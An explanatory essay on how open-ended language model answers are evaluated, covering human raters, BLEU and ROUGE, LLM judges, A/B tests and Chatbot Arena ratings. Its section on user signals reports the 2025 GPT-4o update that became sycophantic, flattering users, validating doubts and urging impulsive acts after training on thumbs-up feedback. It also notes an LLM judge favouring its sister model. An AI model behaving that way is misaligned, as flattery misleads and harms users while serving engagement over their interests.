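# Human labels as the evaluation signal for open-ended language model answers: necessity, cost and reliability

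## What is the claim that only human labels can evaluate open-ended answers?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and that people use by typing requests. Anyone who builds or buys one needs a way to tell its good answers from its bad ones. A script can easily check the answer to a sum or a multiple-choice question against a key. Many requests have no key, because many different replies would satisfy the person asking. A free-form reply to such a request is called an open-ended answer, and researchers have mostly judged these answers by asking people what they think of them.

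Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for help writing to a landlord who wants more rent and has still not dealt with the damp. One model drafts the letter: "Dear Mr Hale, the bedroom wall has been wet since October. Please send a builder before we discuss any increase." Another offers advice: "Keep rent out of it for now. Photograph the mould, list each date you reported it, and ask for repairs within fourteen days." Either could serve the tenant well. The only word they share is "the", so a program that scores answers by counting shared words would give one of them close to zero if the other were the reference answer. The request does not settle which is better, so somebody has to read both and decide.

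A person who judges an answer is a rater, and the recorded judgement is a human label. Raters can be crowd raters, who come from the general public, or expert raters, who know the subject (here, perhaps a housing lawyer). A rater may give each answer a mark or make a pairwise comparison by picking the better of two. If the lawyer writes her own letter as a standard for judging the others, that letter is a reference answer. An automatic metric is a score that a computer produces without a human rater, whether by counting the words an answer shares with a reference or by prompting another LLM to judge it.

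Labels are reliable when they stay consistent between raters, occasions or repeated studies. They are valid when they capture the quality that the study set out to measure. Raters who always choose the longer letter are perfectly reliable, but their labels may not measure the quality of the advice at all. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of personalised content generation, reports an example with an LLM as judge. The judge's scores stayed fairly stable over repeated evaluations, but the effects they showed did not always run in the same direction as those in the sample that people reviewed. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) uses "reliability" more broadly to include agreement with human ratings, which is closer to validity as defined here.

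### The wording of the claim

Yang, Jin and colleagues claimed that only human labels can evaluate such answers in *Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Practice* (April 2023), a guide to choosing between an LLM and a smaller, specialised model for a given job. Most of the guide compares the two types of model on published tests of tasks such as translation, classification and question answering. Section 4.6 covers real-world use, where there are few such tests. The authors write that evaluation there "can only rely on feedback from human labelers". Because human evaluation is complex and costly, they write, there was "no massive and systematic comparison between fine-tuned models and LLMs yet".

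Those two sentences contain four claims:

- Real requests come without a formal task or metric.
- The evaluation of answers to them therefore rests on human labels alone.
- Human labels are complex and costly to collect.
- For that reason, nobody had yet compared fine-tuned models with general LLMs systematically and on a large scale.

Any one of these claims could be false while the others hold. Whether labels are expensive depends on wages, time and study design, and that can change without anyone finding a substitute for raters. The claim that a comparison was missing described the literature in April 2023, and a single large study could have made it out of date. The word "only" matters most, and it applies under a condition, since the sentence begins "Without any formalized tasks or metrics". A housing adviser could write down what a good reply to the tenant must contain (the damp, a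 deadline, a civil tone), which would make the task partly formal. Yang and colleagues treat the lack of a formal task as a fact about real use, but to some extent it depends on how much work anyone has put into defining the task.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024) published the journal version of the survey a year later, in April 2024, and kept the passage almost word for word.

### How real requests differ from test sets

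Yang and colleagues give three reasons why real requests differ from academic test sets. Users are not experts, so their input is messy, with typos, colloquialisms and sometimes more than one language. Their requests often fit no category that researchers have defined, and one message may ask for several things. Users also leave part of their intention unsaid, such as the format they would like, or want something that only a follow-up question would reveal.

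These are all reasons why a request may be hard to answer, but only some of them make the answer hard to score, and the survey conflates the two. For example, "wats 15 percent of 80 pls" is noisy input, but a script can check that the answer is 12. Unstated intentions can make scoring hard because they can affect which reply is better. If the tenant hopes to stay in the flat for years, the gentler reply is probably better, but it may not be if she is about to leave.

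A hired rater cannot see that intention either. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) acknowledged this difficulty in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the instruction-following model InstructGPT. Their main metric was the preference of contractors, who they noted might misread what users wanted because they had not written the requests. Such labels record what a third party thinks of an answer, which is only indirect evidence of whether it helped the person who asked.

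The survey cites the same paper for its claim that public test sets do not reflect how people use these models. Contractors sorted requests from OpenAI's customers and classed about 57% as open-ended generation or brainstorming. About 18% were classification or question answering, which are common in academic test sets partly because automatic metrics can score them. The customers were a narrow group of people trying out earlier InstructGPT models on OpenAI's Playground page before ChatGPT existed, and their requests were overwhelmingly in English.

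Later counts from broader groups of users show a similar pattern. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, started with 37,426 English requests to GPT-4 from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to sort the requests by whether they allowed one valid response or several, which gave 8,817 closed requests and 26,070 open-ended ones. This ratio of about one to three doesn't describe all traffic, because the researchers kept only short, non-toxic requests and revised ambiguous ones for clarity. Creative writing of some kind made up 58% of the open-ended requests.

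OpenAI's study of its own users, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), suggests a similar mixture. In messages from about 1.1 million conversations, practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of use. The study's distinction between guidance and information roughly matches the one between open and closed requests. The Boston Marathon qualifying times are the same facts for everyone who asks, but a good training plan depends on the runner's goals and fitness.

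Most real requests probably lack a formal task or metric. But a sizeable minority have an answer that a script could check once somebody supplied an answer key, so the claim that only human labels can evaluate answers is too strong for those requests.

### Two senses of "fine-tuned"

The comparison that the survey found missing, between LLMs and fine-tuned models, depends on how the two are defined. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no universally recognised definitions existed and propose their own. They define LLMs as huge models trained on large amounts of data "without tuning on data for specific tasks", and fine-tuned models as typically smaller models that have been trained further on data for one particular task.

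In a footnote, Yang and colleagues count models with fewer than 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as fine-tuned models, because most academic laboratories could not fine-tune a model as large as Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion. In the journal version, they softened the footnote to say only that users can fine-tune models below the threshold.

Chat models have had a good deal of further training, so a literal contrast between LLMs and fine-tuned models would count ChatGPT among the fine-tuned models. Ouyang and colleagues describe this further training. They started from GPT-3, which had only learned to predict the next word, and trained it on about 13,000 requests paired with good answers written by contractors. Contractors then ranked alternative outputs for some 33,000 requests, and the researchers used these rankings to train a second model, the reward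 model, to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, they adjusted the main model by trial and error towards answers that the reward model scored highly. Chatterji and colleagues explain that ChatGPT's makers still divide the work into "pre-training" on general text and "post-training" on what makes a good response.

In the journal version of the survey, Yang and colleagues added that LLMs typically still need fine-tuning on diverse instructions, and then training on human feedback, before they respond well to open-ended requests.

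"Fine-tuned" can therefore describe two kinds of model. The survey uses it for a model tuned to one task, such as summarising news articles, but a chat model is also fine-tuned, on a wide mix of requests, so that it will follow instructions in general. The survey called for a comparison between the task-specific model and the general one. A model's size is a poor guide to which kind it is. The smallest InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters, far below the survey's threshold, yet it was a general assistant, and raters preferred its outputs to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

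### Where the survey pulls against itself

Yang and colleagues recommend LLMs as evaluators about a page before they say that evaluation can only rely on human labelers. They report that GPT-4's scores for summaries correlate with human judgements much better than those of other methods, and that LLM-based evaluators also align well with people on other kinds of generated text. If they are right, human raters were not the only source of usable scores even in April 2023.

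*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) tested how closely GPT-4's scores for summaries match human ratings. GPT-4 was given a description of the task and the criteria, wrote out evaluation steps, and then gave a score. Averaged over four qualities of a summary, its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, where 1 means two rankings have the same order and 0 means they are unrelated. This was the highest correlation among the methods tested, far above ROUGE-L, a word-overlap metric, at 0.165, but much closer to UniEval, a trained scoring model, at 0.474. GPT-4 also gave higher scores to summaries by its sister model GPT-3.5 than to human-written ones, even where human judges preferred the human version. The paper mentions this risk of bias.

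A summary can be checked against its source text, so it is arguably not an open-ended answer, but I doubt that is enough to defend the survey. Yang and colleagues make the same distinction, classing summarisation and translation as converting one text into another and keeping "open-ended" for text that a model writes from scratch.

 

Liu and colleagues also tested replies in conversation, where many different replies would do, and there the correlation was higher, at 0.588.

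The two passages are easier to reconcile given that Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4's scores by their correlation with human ratings. "Only human labels" can mean that no other signal exists, and the GPT-4 result is evidence against that. It can also mean that any other signal needs human labels to show that it works. The GPT-4 result is no evidence against this weaker claim, because the test assumed it.

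Other researchers of the period mostly did not claim that only humans could evaluate open-ended answers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) noted that open-ended tests often lack reference answers and concluded that they need "human or LLMs evaluators". *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) called human evaluation a "natural choice" where automatic evaluation is unsuitable. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) called human evaluation "indispensable", although it also tested a replacement. By 2026 the weaker claim was common. For example, *QQJ* (2026), a proposal for scalable evaluation, treats human judgement as the "ultimate reference standard", with automated evaluators working alongside it. Even the weaker claim has critics. *Beyond Probabilities*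 (2024) traces the description of human evaluation as a "gold standard" to papers from 2019 and 2020, and cites work from 2023 that disputes it.

Human raters had already compared LLMs with fine-tuned models on one task, news summarization, but not across the range of things that people actually ask for. Earlier in the survey, Yang and colleagues report that people tended to prefer news summaries by LLMs to those by fine-tuned models such as Brio and Pegasus, although the fine-tuned models had much better ROUGE scores.

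The survey offers popularity as evidence instead of that comparison. The authors write that the success of LLMs such as ChatGPT has "confirmed the superiority of LLMs to some extent". Popularity is not a human label, since nobody shows users two answers to the same request and records which one they choose. If popularity counts as evidence of quality, then human labels are not the only evidence, which is hard to reconcile with what the authors said two sentences earlier. Popularity also depends on much besides answer quality, such as price, publicity and the convenience of using a single chat window for every purpose. Chatterji and colleagues report that 700 million people a week were using ChatGPT by July 2025. Few of them are likely to have given the same request to a model fine-tuned for their particular task, so even that many users is very weak evidence of which model would have given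 the better answer.

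## When can an open-ended answer be scored without asking a rater?

Most researchers who built text-generating systems in 2023 scored them by computer, although Yang and colleagues wrote that year that evaluation could only rely on human labelers. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 110 papers from two 2023 conferences. Of the 102 that evaluated a system, about 94% used automatic metrics and 57% used human evaluation. The most common automatic metrics were BLEU and ROUGE, which both measure word overlap. In about three-quarters of cases, researchers gave no reason for their choice of metric, and few checked whether its scores agreed with human judgements.

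A computer could therefore score an answer without a rater, but whether the score reflects the answer's quality depends on what the computer measures.

### Word overlap with a reference answer

IBM researchers developed BLEU for machine translation. As Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) explain in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, it treats a translation as good to the extent that it resembles one by a professional. The program works with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, it calculates the precision pₙ, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A word earns credit only as many times as it occurs in the reference, so a candidate gains nothing by repeating "the". The program then combines the four precisions:

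BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 when the candidate is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the reference's length and c is the candidate's. Without this penalty, a candidate of just two words likely to appear in the reference could get perfect precision.

*ROUGE* (2004) introduced a similar family of metrics for summaries. They mainly measure recall, the share of the reference that appears in the candidate. One of them, ROUGE-L, uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In the simplest version, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, the score is the length of that series divided by the length of the reference.

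Suppose the housing adviser's reference answer to the tenant is "The landlord must repair the damp before raising the rent." One model gives the same advice in different words, and another copies the sentence but gets one word wrong.

| Candidate | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He cannot charge more until he has fixed the damp." | 2/10 | 1/9 | 0/8 | 0/7 | 0 | 0.20 |
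| "The landlord must repair the damp after raising the rent." | 9/10 | 7/9 | 5/8 | 3/7 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

The correct paraphrase gets a BLEU score of zero because it shares no run of three words with the reference. (Many implementations add a small constant, which makes the score tiny instead of zero.) The second candidate reverses the advice but scores 0.66, because "after" is only one wrong word in ten.

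BLEU worked well for scoring translations, the task it was designed for. Papineni and colleagues asked 20 judges to rate five English translations of each of 50 Chinese sentences, three by machines and two by people. BLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.99 for judges who knew only English and 0.96 for bilingual ones. High correlations were easier to reach because the comparison was between whole systems, so chance differences in the wording of single sentences could average out, and because the five included human translators, which made the differences in quality large. Translations of the same sentence must also convey the same meaning, which limits how much two good ones can differ.

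A reply in conversation has no such limit. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, asked 25 volunteers to rate 100 replies to Twitter conversations and 100 to technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system. On Twitter, the best overlap metric, a version of BLEU that counts matching runs of up to two words, had a Spearman correlation of 0.36 with the ratings, compared with 0.12 for ROUGE. The BLEU correlation fell to 0.20 when the researchers removed punctuation and common words such as "the". On Ubuntu, no metric had a correlation distinguishable from zero. When the researchers split the raters at random into two groups, the groups' scores correlated at about 0.95, so poor ratings can't explain correlations this low. The sample was small, though, with only 100 replies from each source.

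With long answers, a system could also get a good score without answering the question. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, used questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for paragraph-length explanations. Copying out the question five times got a ROUGE-L score of 20.0 on the validation questions, against 18.5 and 16.1 for two published question-answering systems. Their own system, which was top of the public leaderboard, scored 24.4, while the longest human answer to each question scored 21.2 when compared with the other human answers. Yet volunteers choosing between that human answer and the system's preferred the human one 68% of the time and the system's 14% of the time, and called the rest ties.

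The human score is low partly because people who post an answer on Reddit can read the earlier ones and try to add something different. The metric is still flawed, because any set of good answers to "What causes traffic?" will vary, and a metric that gives lower scores for variation will underrate some of them.

BLEU and ROUGE-L still correlate weakly with human judgements of newer models' answers. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MinosEval*, measured how well several metrics reproduced human rankings of six model answers to the same question. They used Kendall's tau, which has the same scale as Spearman's correlation. On 683 Chinese questions, BLEU reached 0.15 and ROUGE-L 0.13. On another 405, based on China's university entrance exam, ROUGE-L fell to 0.05. *BALSAM* (2025), a platform for testing models in Arabic, also reports that both metrics correlate very poorly with manual judgements.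 Terse answers scored better than verbose ones in *BALSAM*, whereas Krishna and colleagues found that longer answers scored better. The direction of the bias presumably depends on the length of the reference answers.

Overlap metrics do sometimes agree well with human judgement. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a set of questions about local knowledge, they correlated above 0.85 with human judgements of whole systems. The researchers attribute this to the many names in the answers, for which an exact match is meaningful. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning, is stronger evidence against the critics because its answers are long. On 45 solutions to problems in German law, BLEU had a correlation of 0.70 with grades from people who marked the solutions blind, and ROUGE had 0.68. With so few solutions, the true figure for BLEU could lie between about 0.5 and 0.8, but even 0.5 is well above what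 Fan and colleagues found. This is probably because a German legal solution must use certain terms and follow certain steps, so a good one resembles the model solution far more than one good letter to a landlord resembles another.

Word overlap is informative when a good answer has to contain particular words. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) points out that researchers have tested metrics on different tasks, with different statistics and with human judgements of varying quality. A metric's correlation with human judgements on one task is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on another.

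### Embedding metrics and trained metrics

One way to fix this problem is to compare meanings instead of words. BERTScore does this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent each word in its context. It matches every word in the candidate answer with the most similar word in the reference, does the same in the other direction, and averages the similarities. "Charge more" would then get some credit for being close to "raising the rent".

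But words with opposite meanings often occur in the same contexts, so "before" and "after" can have similar embeddings too. Liu, Lowe and colleagues give an example from Twitter, where one user wrote that they had never felt sadder and offered to tell the story. Another person replied that they had all day to listen. Earlier embedding metrics gave a high score to the alternative reply "i'm just so happy for you", which the raters scored low.

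BERTScore has had mixed results on open-ended answers, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes it as correlating better with human judgements than BLEU or ROUGE. In Fan and colleagues' tests, it beat both on two sets of English questions but was slightly worse than BLEU on the larger Chinese set. *CUS-QA* reports that it did worse than simple word matching. BERTScore may also barely separate the models. In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026), which includes questions such as the best way to learn a language, the models' scores for single-word overlap differed by a factor of 13, while their BERTScores all lay between 83.3% and 84.8%.

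BERTScore needs a reference answer but no human ratings. Trained metrics do need ratings, because developers build them by training a model to predict the scores that people gave to many texts. COMET is one such metric for translation, and InstructGPT's reward model uses the same idea.

A trained metric can be more consistent than any single rater because it averages over many people's quirks. But it can't correct a mistake that the raters share, so if they all overrated long letters, it will too. It may also fail on kinds of text that its raters never saw. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) lists poor performance in new domains as a weakness of both embedding metrics and trained ones.

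A scoring model can be trained without human labels but still need them to check its reliability. Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a set of small scoring models called OmniScore on about 564,000 texts rated by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 instead of people. To justify this, they compared GPT-4.1's ratings with human ones on a subset and found an agreement index of 0.90, where 1 is perfect. They then tested OmniScore on 8,617 items, each rated by two people.

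The agreement figure is limited evidence that either source can tell better texts from worse, because people gave the test items an average of 4.33 out of 5. The index compares the spread of the ratings with the largest spread possible, so when nearly every rating is a 4 or a 5, two sources will agree closely even if neither can judge quality. The test also provides the least evidence about chat replies, the most open-ended kind of answer. They made up 14% of the training data, but the human-rated test contained only translations, summaries, headlines, paraphrases and answers to questions.

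### Checking the parts that a computer can verify

Some properties of an answer are matters of fact, so software can check them without a reference text or a rating. A script can confirm that a letter is under 200 words, that a table has the requested columns, or that a poem has fourteen lines. Programmers can write tests that run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. A proof assistant, a program for checking formal mathematics, can verify that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones.

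These checks are far more trustworthy than word overlap, but each covers only part of what makes an answer good. A program that passes its tests can still fail on untested inputs or be too tangled to maintain. A verified proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement expresses the intended theorem. Verification also doesn't measure which of two correct proofs explains more to a student.

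Factual claims are harder to check, because a program must first find them. VeriScore, which Jahan and colleagues use, picks out the verifiable claims in a long answer and checks whether they are accurate. Fan and colleagues use one language model to extract the key points of a reference answer and a second to judge whether each candidate answer implies them. Unlike BLEU, this check can accept a paraphrase. Both methods rely on models that can make mistakes, but the questions those models answer have right answers.

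Fan and colleagues apply the key-point check only to what they call factoid questions, whose answers must contain certain facts. A request for the five highest mountains is factoid, even though the answer may be a paragraph long, but a request for a homophone joke is not. Of the 683 Chinese questions they class as open-ended, 299 were factoid, as were 96 of a sample of 500 English questions. The non-factoid questions had no key points to check, so they asked an LLM to rank the answers instead.

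People have often not built checks for everyday uses of LLMs. Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, sorted common workplace uses into six kinds, including summarising, reviewing work and structuring data, and found suitable benchmarks for only four. The lack of benchmarks doesn't show that tests are impossible. Structuring data, for instance, seems like something a script could often check.

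In the tenant's case, a script can confirm that each draft mentions the damp, gives the landlord a deadline and stays under a page, and a legal database can confirm that any law it cites exists. Two drafts may pass all these checks even though one is stern and opens with the damp, while the other is friendly and opens with three years of prompt payment. The checks can't show which one the tenant should send, because they only set a minimum standard and so rank answers only when some fail.

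Qualities other than factual accuracy seem to matter a good deal to people who choose between answers. Jahan and colleagues scored about 5,000 pairs of long answers on nine qualities and fitted a simple statistical model to see which best predicted the human choice. Coherence and completeness had the most weight, and factual accuracy had a moderate amount. These estimates are rough. Relevance had a negative weight, probably because the two answers in a pair seldom differed on it or because the tool for scoring it was poor. The weights also reflect what people preferred, and a rater who misses a false claim will not mark an answer down for it. A fact check can therefore be most useful when it disagrees with the raters.

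### What users do, and what happens next

Another approach is to release the model and track how people use it. Companies collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, count how many people return, and run A/B tests, in which they give some users a new version and compare their behaviour with everyone else's. This avoids one weakness of hired raters, who have to guess what the person asking wanted.

Some of these signals are still human labels, though. A thumbs-up is a label from a user. A client who pays for a report, or a programmer who merges a model's code into a shared project, has also judged the work, usually with more at stake than a rater has. Retention is hard to interpret because, like popularity, it is not a label of any particular answer.

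OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of such signals going wrong. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company knew beforehand:

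- The offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test requests covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. None of the tests that decided on a release measured sycophancy.
- In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The company looked at thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.
- Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before release, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

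OpenAI followed the users' preference and later described this as "the wrong call". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports from current and former employees that the update, known internally as HH, was one of a handful of candidates. It stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought its answers did too much to keep the conversation going.

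The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. The accounts can both be true if the team's worries never reached the formal review, but the second makes it seem more likely that OpenAI chose between two kinds of evidence than that it missed the problem.

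User feedback had also helped cause the problem. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so training pushed the model towards answers that users had liked. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An A/B test of whether users like the result is not an independent check, because it measures much the same thing that the training had just increased. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

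The evidence doesn't show that the A/B test got users' preferences wrong. The complaints after the release came from the most vocal users, who may not have been typical, and OpenAI has not published figures for the rest. Perhaps most people who saw the new version went on liking it. OpenAI withdrew the update because it judged that a model that flatters people is worse for them even if they enjoy it, and its published principles for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy. Click data could not have settled whether flattery is bad for users. This is also a single case, and it became public because it went wrong; companies don't write postmortems when user data and expert testers agree.

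Retention has the same ambiguity. An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company looks at whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is often true, but OpenAI's study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on ChatGPT use and well-being found that extended daily use was correlated with worse outcomes for users. This may be because unhappy people use chatbots more. Either way, a rise in daily visits could reflect better answers or greater dependence.

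The tenant ultimately wants a dry bedroom, so her letter can be scored by whether the landlord sends a builder, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the prose. A housing charity could randomly give half its clients letters from one model and half letters from another, then count the repairs to learn which model's letters worked better. It would need many clients, since most of the variation would come from the landlords, and it would have to wait months for the result. It would also have to decide whether a repair followed by an eviction counts as a success.

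### Which answers leave only human judgement

Human judgement is the only source of truth about which of two open-ended answers is better when two conditions hold: both answers pass every check that anyone can write down, and no observable event, other than someone's opinion or reaction, would show which one served its purpose. The homophone joke meets both conditions. A program can confirm that it contains a homophone, but whether it is funny depends on people finding it so. The tenant's letters meet only the first condition. An observable outcome would show which letter served its purpose, but observing it would be slow and expensive, so a rater's opinion is a substitute.

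The judgement can come directly from a rater or a user, or a trained metric or LLM judge can derive it from earlier labels. Either way, there is no further standard to check it against. People also have to decide what to check and which outcomes count for answers that fall outside this definition, but they can decide once for a whole class of requests, whereas each joke needs a person's verdict or a prediction of it.

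## How are raters' judgements turned into a score?

To compare two models, evaluators have to collect and combine many human labels, and the final score depends on how they do this.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose the housing charity wants to choose a model to draft its clients' letters. It starts by sampling requests, ideally at random from those its clients have sent, because the mix of requests affects how large a difference it will find between models. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) show this in *Chatbot Arena*, their paper on a public site where visitors vote on models' answers. They compared GPT-4 with the open model Llama 2 70B on samples of requests from different topics, using another LLM, GPT-4 Turbo, as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53.3% of those on film recommendations. A charity that tested only easy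 letters could wrongly conclude that the weaker model was just as good.

The charity then sends each request to both models, with the settings it plans to use in practice. An LLM can give a different answer each time, so staff should keep the first one and not pick the best of several. They remove any clue to which model wrote which letter, and shuffle the order so that neither model always comes first. Chatbot Arena similarly filters out conversations that name a model or its maker.

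The instructions given to raters also affect the score. If the charity only asks raters to "pick the better letter", each rater has to decide whether a friendly tone matters more than a correct legal citation. The charity could instead tell raters to check every legal claim first, which would take longer and probably favour a different kind of letter.

Some raters will not read carefully, whatever the instructions are. Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021), in *GENIE Toward Reproducible and Standardized Human Evaluation for Text Generation*, planted test questions among the real ones. Some showed the reference answer in place of the model's, which raters should mark as good. Others showed the reference answer to a different question, which looks plausible at a glance but is almost always wrong. In an evaluation of translation systems, they removed only 5 of 88 raters this way, but in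 earlier trials such raters had done up to half of the work.

Finally, the charity combines the labels. Suppose its raters preferred model A's letter for 96 requests and model B's for 64, and called the other 40 ties. A's win rate is 60% if the charity leaves out the ties, and 58% if it counts each one as half a win. Either figure is legitimate, but readers need to know which one is reported.

### What each format can show

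On a rating scale, a rater marks each answer separately, perhaps from 1 for "useless" to 5 for "ready to send". The marks show whether an answer is good enough, which matters to a charity that would rather send no letter than a bad one. But one rater may give a 4 where another would give a 3, and averaging the marks counts the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5.

People's standards can also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, where visitors can pick a winner, call a tie or say that both answers are bad. It used only pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. In the fourteen pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The rise also appeared within votes from the same internet address, so new, harsher voters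 do not fully explain it. Yet the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat in 2024.

Chen and colleagues conclude that better models had raised people's expectations of all models. They could adjust for language and difficulty tags, but their data didn't include the text of the requests, which may have become harder in ways the tags missed. Either way, a rating from 2023 probably doesn't mean the same as an identical rating from 2024.

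A pairwise comparison is less exposed to this problem because the other answer provides the standard. Chiang and colleagues chose it for Chatbot Arena because it is hard to get a large crowd to apply one grading scheme. But a preference doesn't show whether either answer is good, or how much better the winner is. A tie button helps a little, because raters who see no difference would otherwise have to guess, which pulls the win rate towards 50%. However, raters in a hurry can use it to avoid deciding.

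In the third format, raters mark the errors in an answer. Translation researchers developed the best-known version, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A rater highlights each error, classifies it (for example, as a mistranslation or a grammatical slip) and rates its severity. A program adds up the severity weights. In a common scheme, a minor error adds 1 point to the penalty and a major one adds 5, so a letter with one wrong legal deadline and three typos would have a penalty of 5 + 3 × 1 = 8.

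Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a simpler protocol. The rater highlights the errors and labels each as minor or major, without classifying them further, and then gives the whole text a score from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first makes the rater read closely before scoring. The rater chooses the final score directly, so it doesn't depend on a fixed formula in which, for example, one wrong deadline counts as much as five typos.

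Error marking is the most useful format for someone who wants to improve a model, because it shows where the model went wrong. It suits translation because the source text determines what the translation should say. It misses many weaknesses in open-ended answers. A dull, timid letter to the landlord may contain no errors and get a perfect MQM score. An ESA rater could give it a lower overall score, but the highlighted errors would not show why.

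### From win rates to ratings

A win rate is enough to compare two models. With hundreds of models, evaluators can't test every pair equally often, and a model that has mostly met weak opponents will have a flattering win rate. The usual solution is to give each model a rating R and assume that the difference between two ratings determines how often one model beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

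If A is rated 1,300 and B 1,200, the exponent is −100/400 = −0.25, and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so A should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of comparisons. The formula can also be reversed to convert a win rate into a rating lead. A 55% win rate means odds of 55 to 45, or 1.22, and 400 times the base-10 logarithm of 1.22 gives a lead of about 35 points. For the charity's choice about ties, a 60% win rate is a lead of about 70 points and a 58% win rate is a lead of about 56.

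This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. The Elo system used in chess has the same curve but updates the ratings after every game, so the order of the games affects the result. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model uses all the votes at once to find the ratings that make them most probable. Chatbot Arena began with Elo ratings and later switched to Bradley–Terry for better statistical estimates. Chiang and colleagues write the formula with e instead of 10 and without the 400, which changes the units (one of their units is about 174 points) but not the predicted win rates.

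Only differences between ratings matter, so evaluators have to fix one model's rating at an arbitrary value. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) explains that Chatbot Arena set Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, at 1,114. It also explains that the site counted a decisive vote as two wins for the preferred model and a tie as one win for each, which made a tie worth half a win.

### What a single ranking assumes

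Because each model has a single rating, leads add up. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100 points, then A leads C by 200 points and should beat it 76% of the time. A leaderboard can therefore rank models that raters have never compared directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

Preferences that run in a circle break this assumption. If A's letters beat B's 60% of the time, B's beat C's 60% of the time, and C's beat A's 60% of the time, the best the model can do is give all three the same rating and predict 50% for every pair, which is wrong each time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of methods for training models on preferences, explains that circles arise when different attributes decide different comparisons. Raters might prefer A to B for its legal accuracy, B to C for its warmth, and C to A because C is half as long.

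Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each rater is consistent. If one rater ranks the letters A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so any overall ranking contradicts the majority on at least one pair.

Circles seem to be a small problem in practice, at least on Chatbot Arena. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) found that 4.2% of the pattern in the site's votes was circular, meaning that no set of ratings could reproduce that part. Simulated votes with no real circles averaged 2.5% through chance alone.

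Ratings can also put models in the right order but misstate the gaps between them. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), the larger version of Llama 3 beat the smaller one in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, a lead of about 105 rating points. Their results against other models implied a win rate of only 60.3%, or about 73 points. A buyer choosing between two models from the same family should therefore look at their direct results if there are enough of them.

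### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena opened in 2023 as an academic project and later became a company, LMArena, now called Arena. A visitor types any request and sees answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting and learns the models' names only after voting. Arena's *FAQ* states that votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the rankings.

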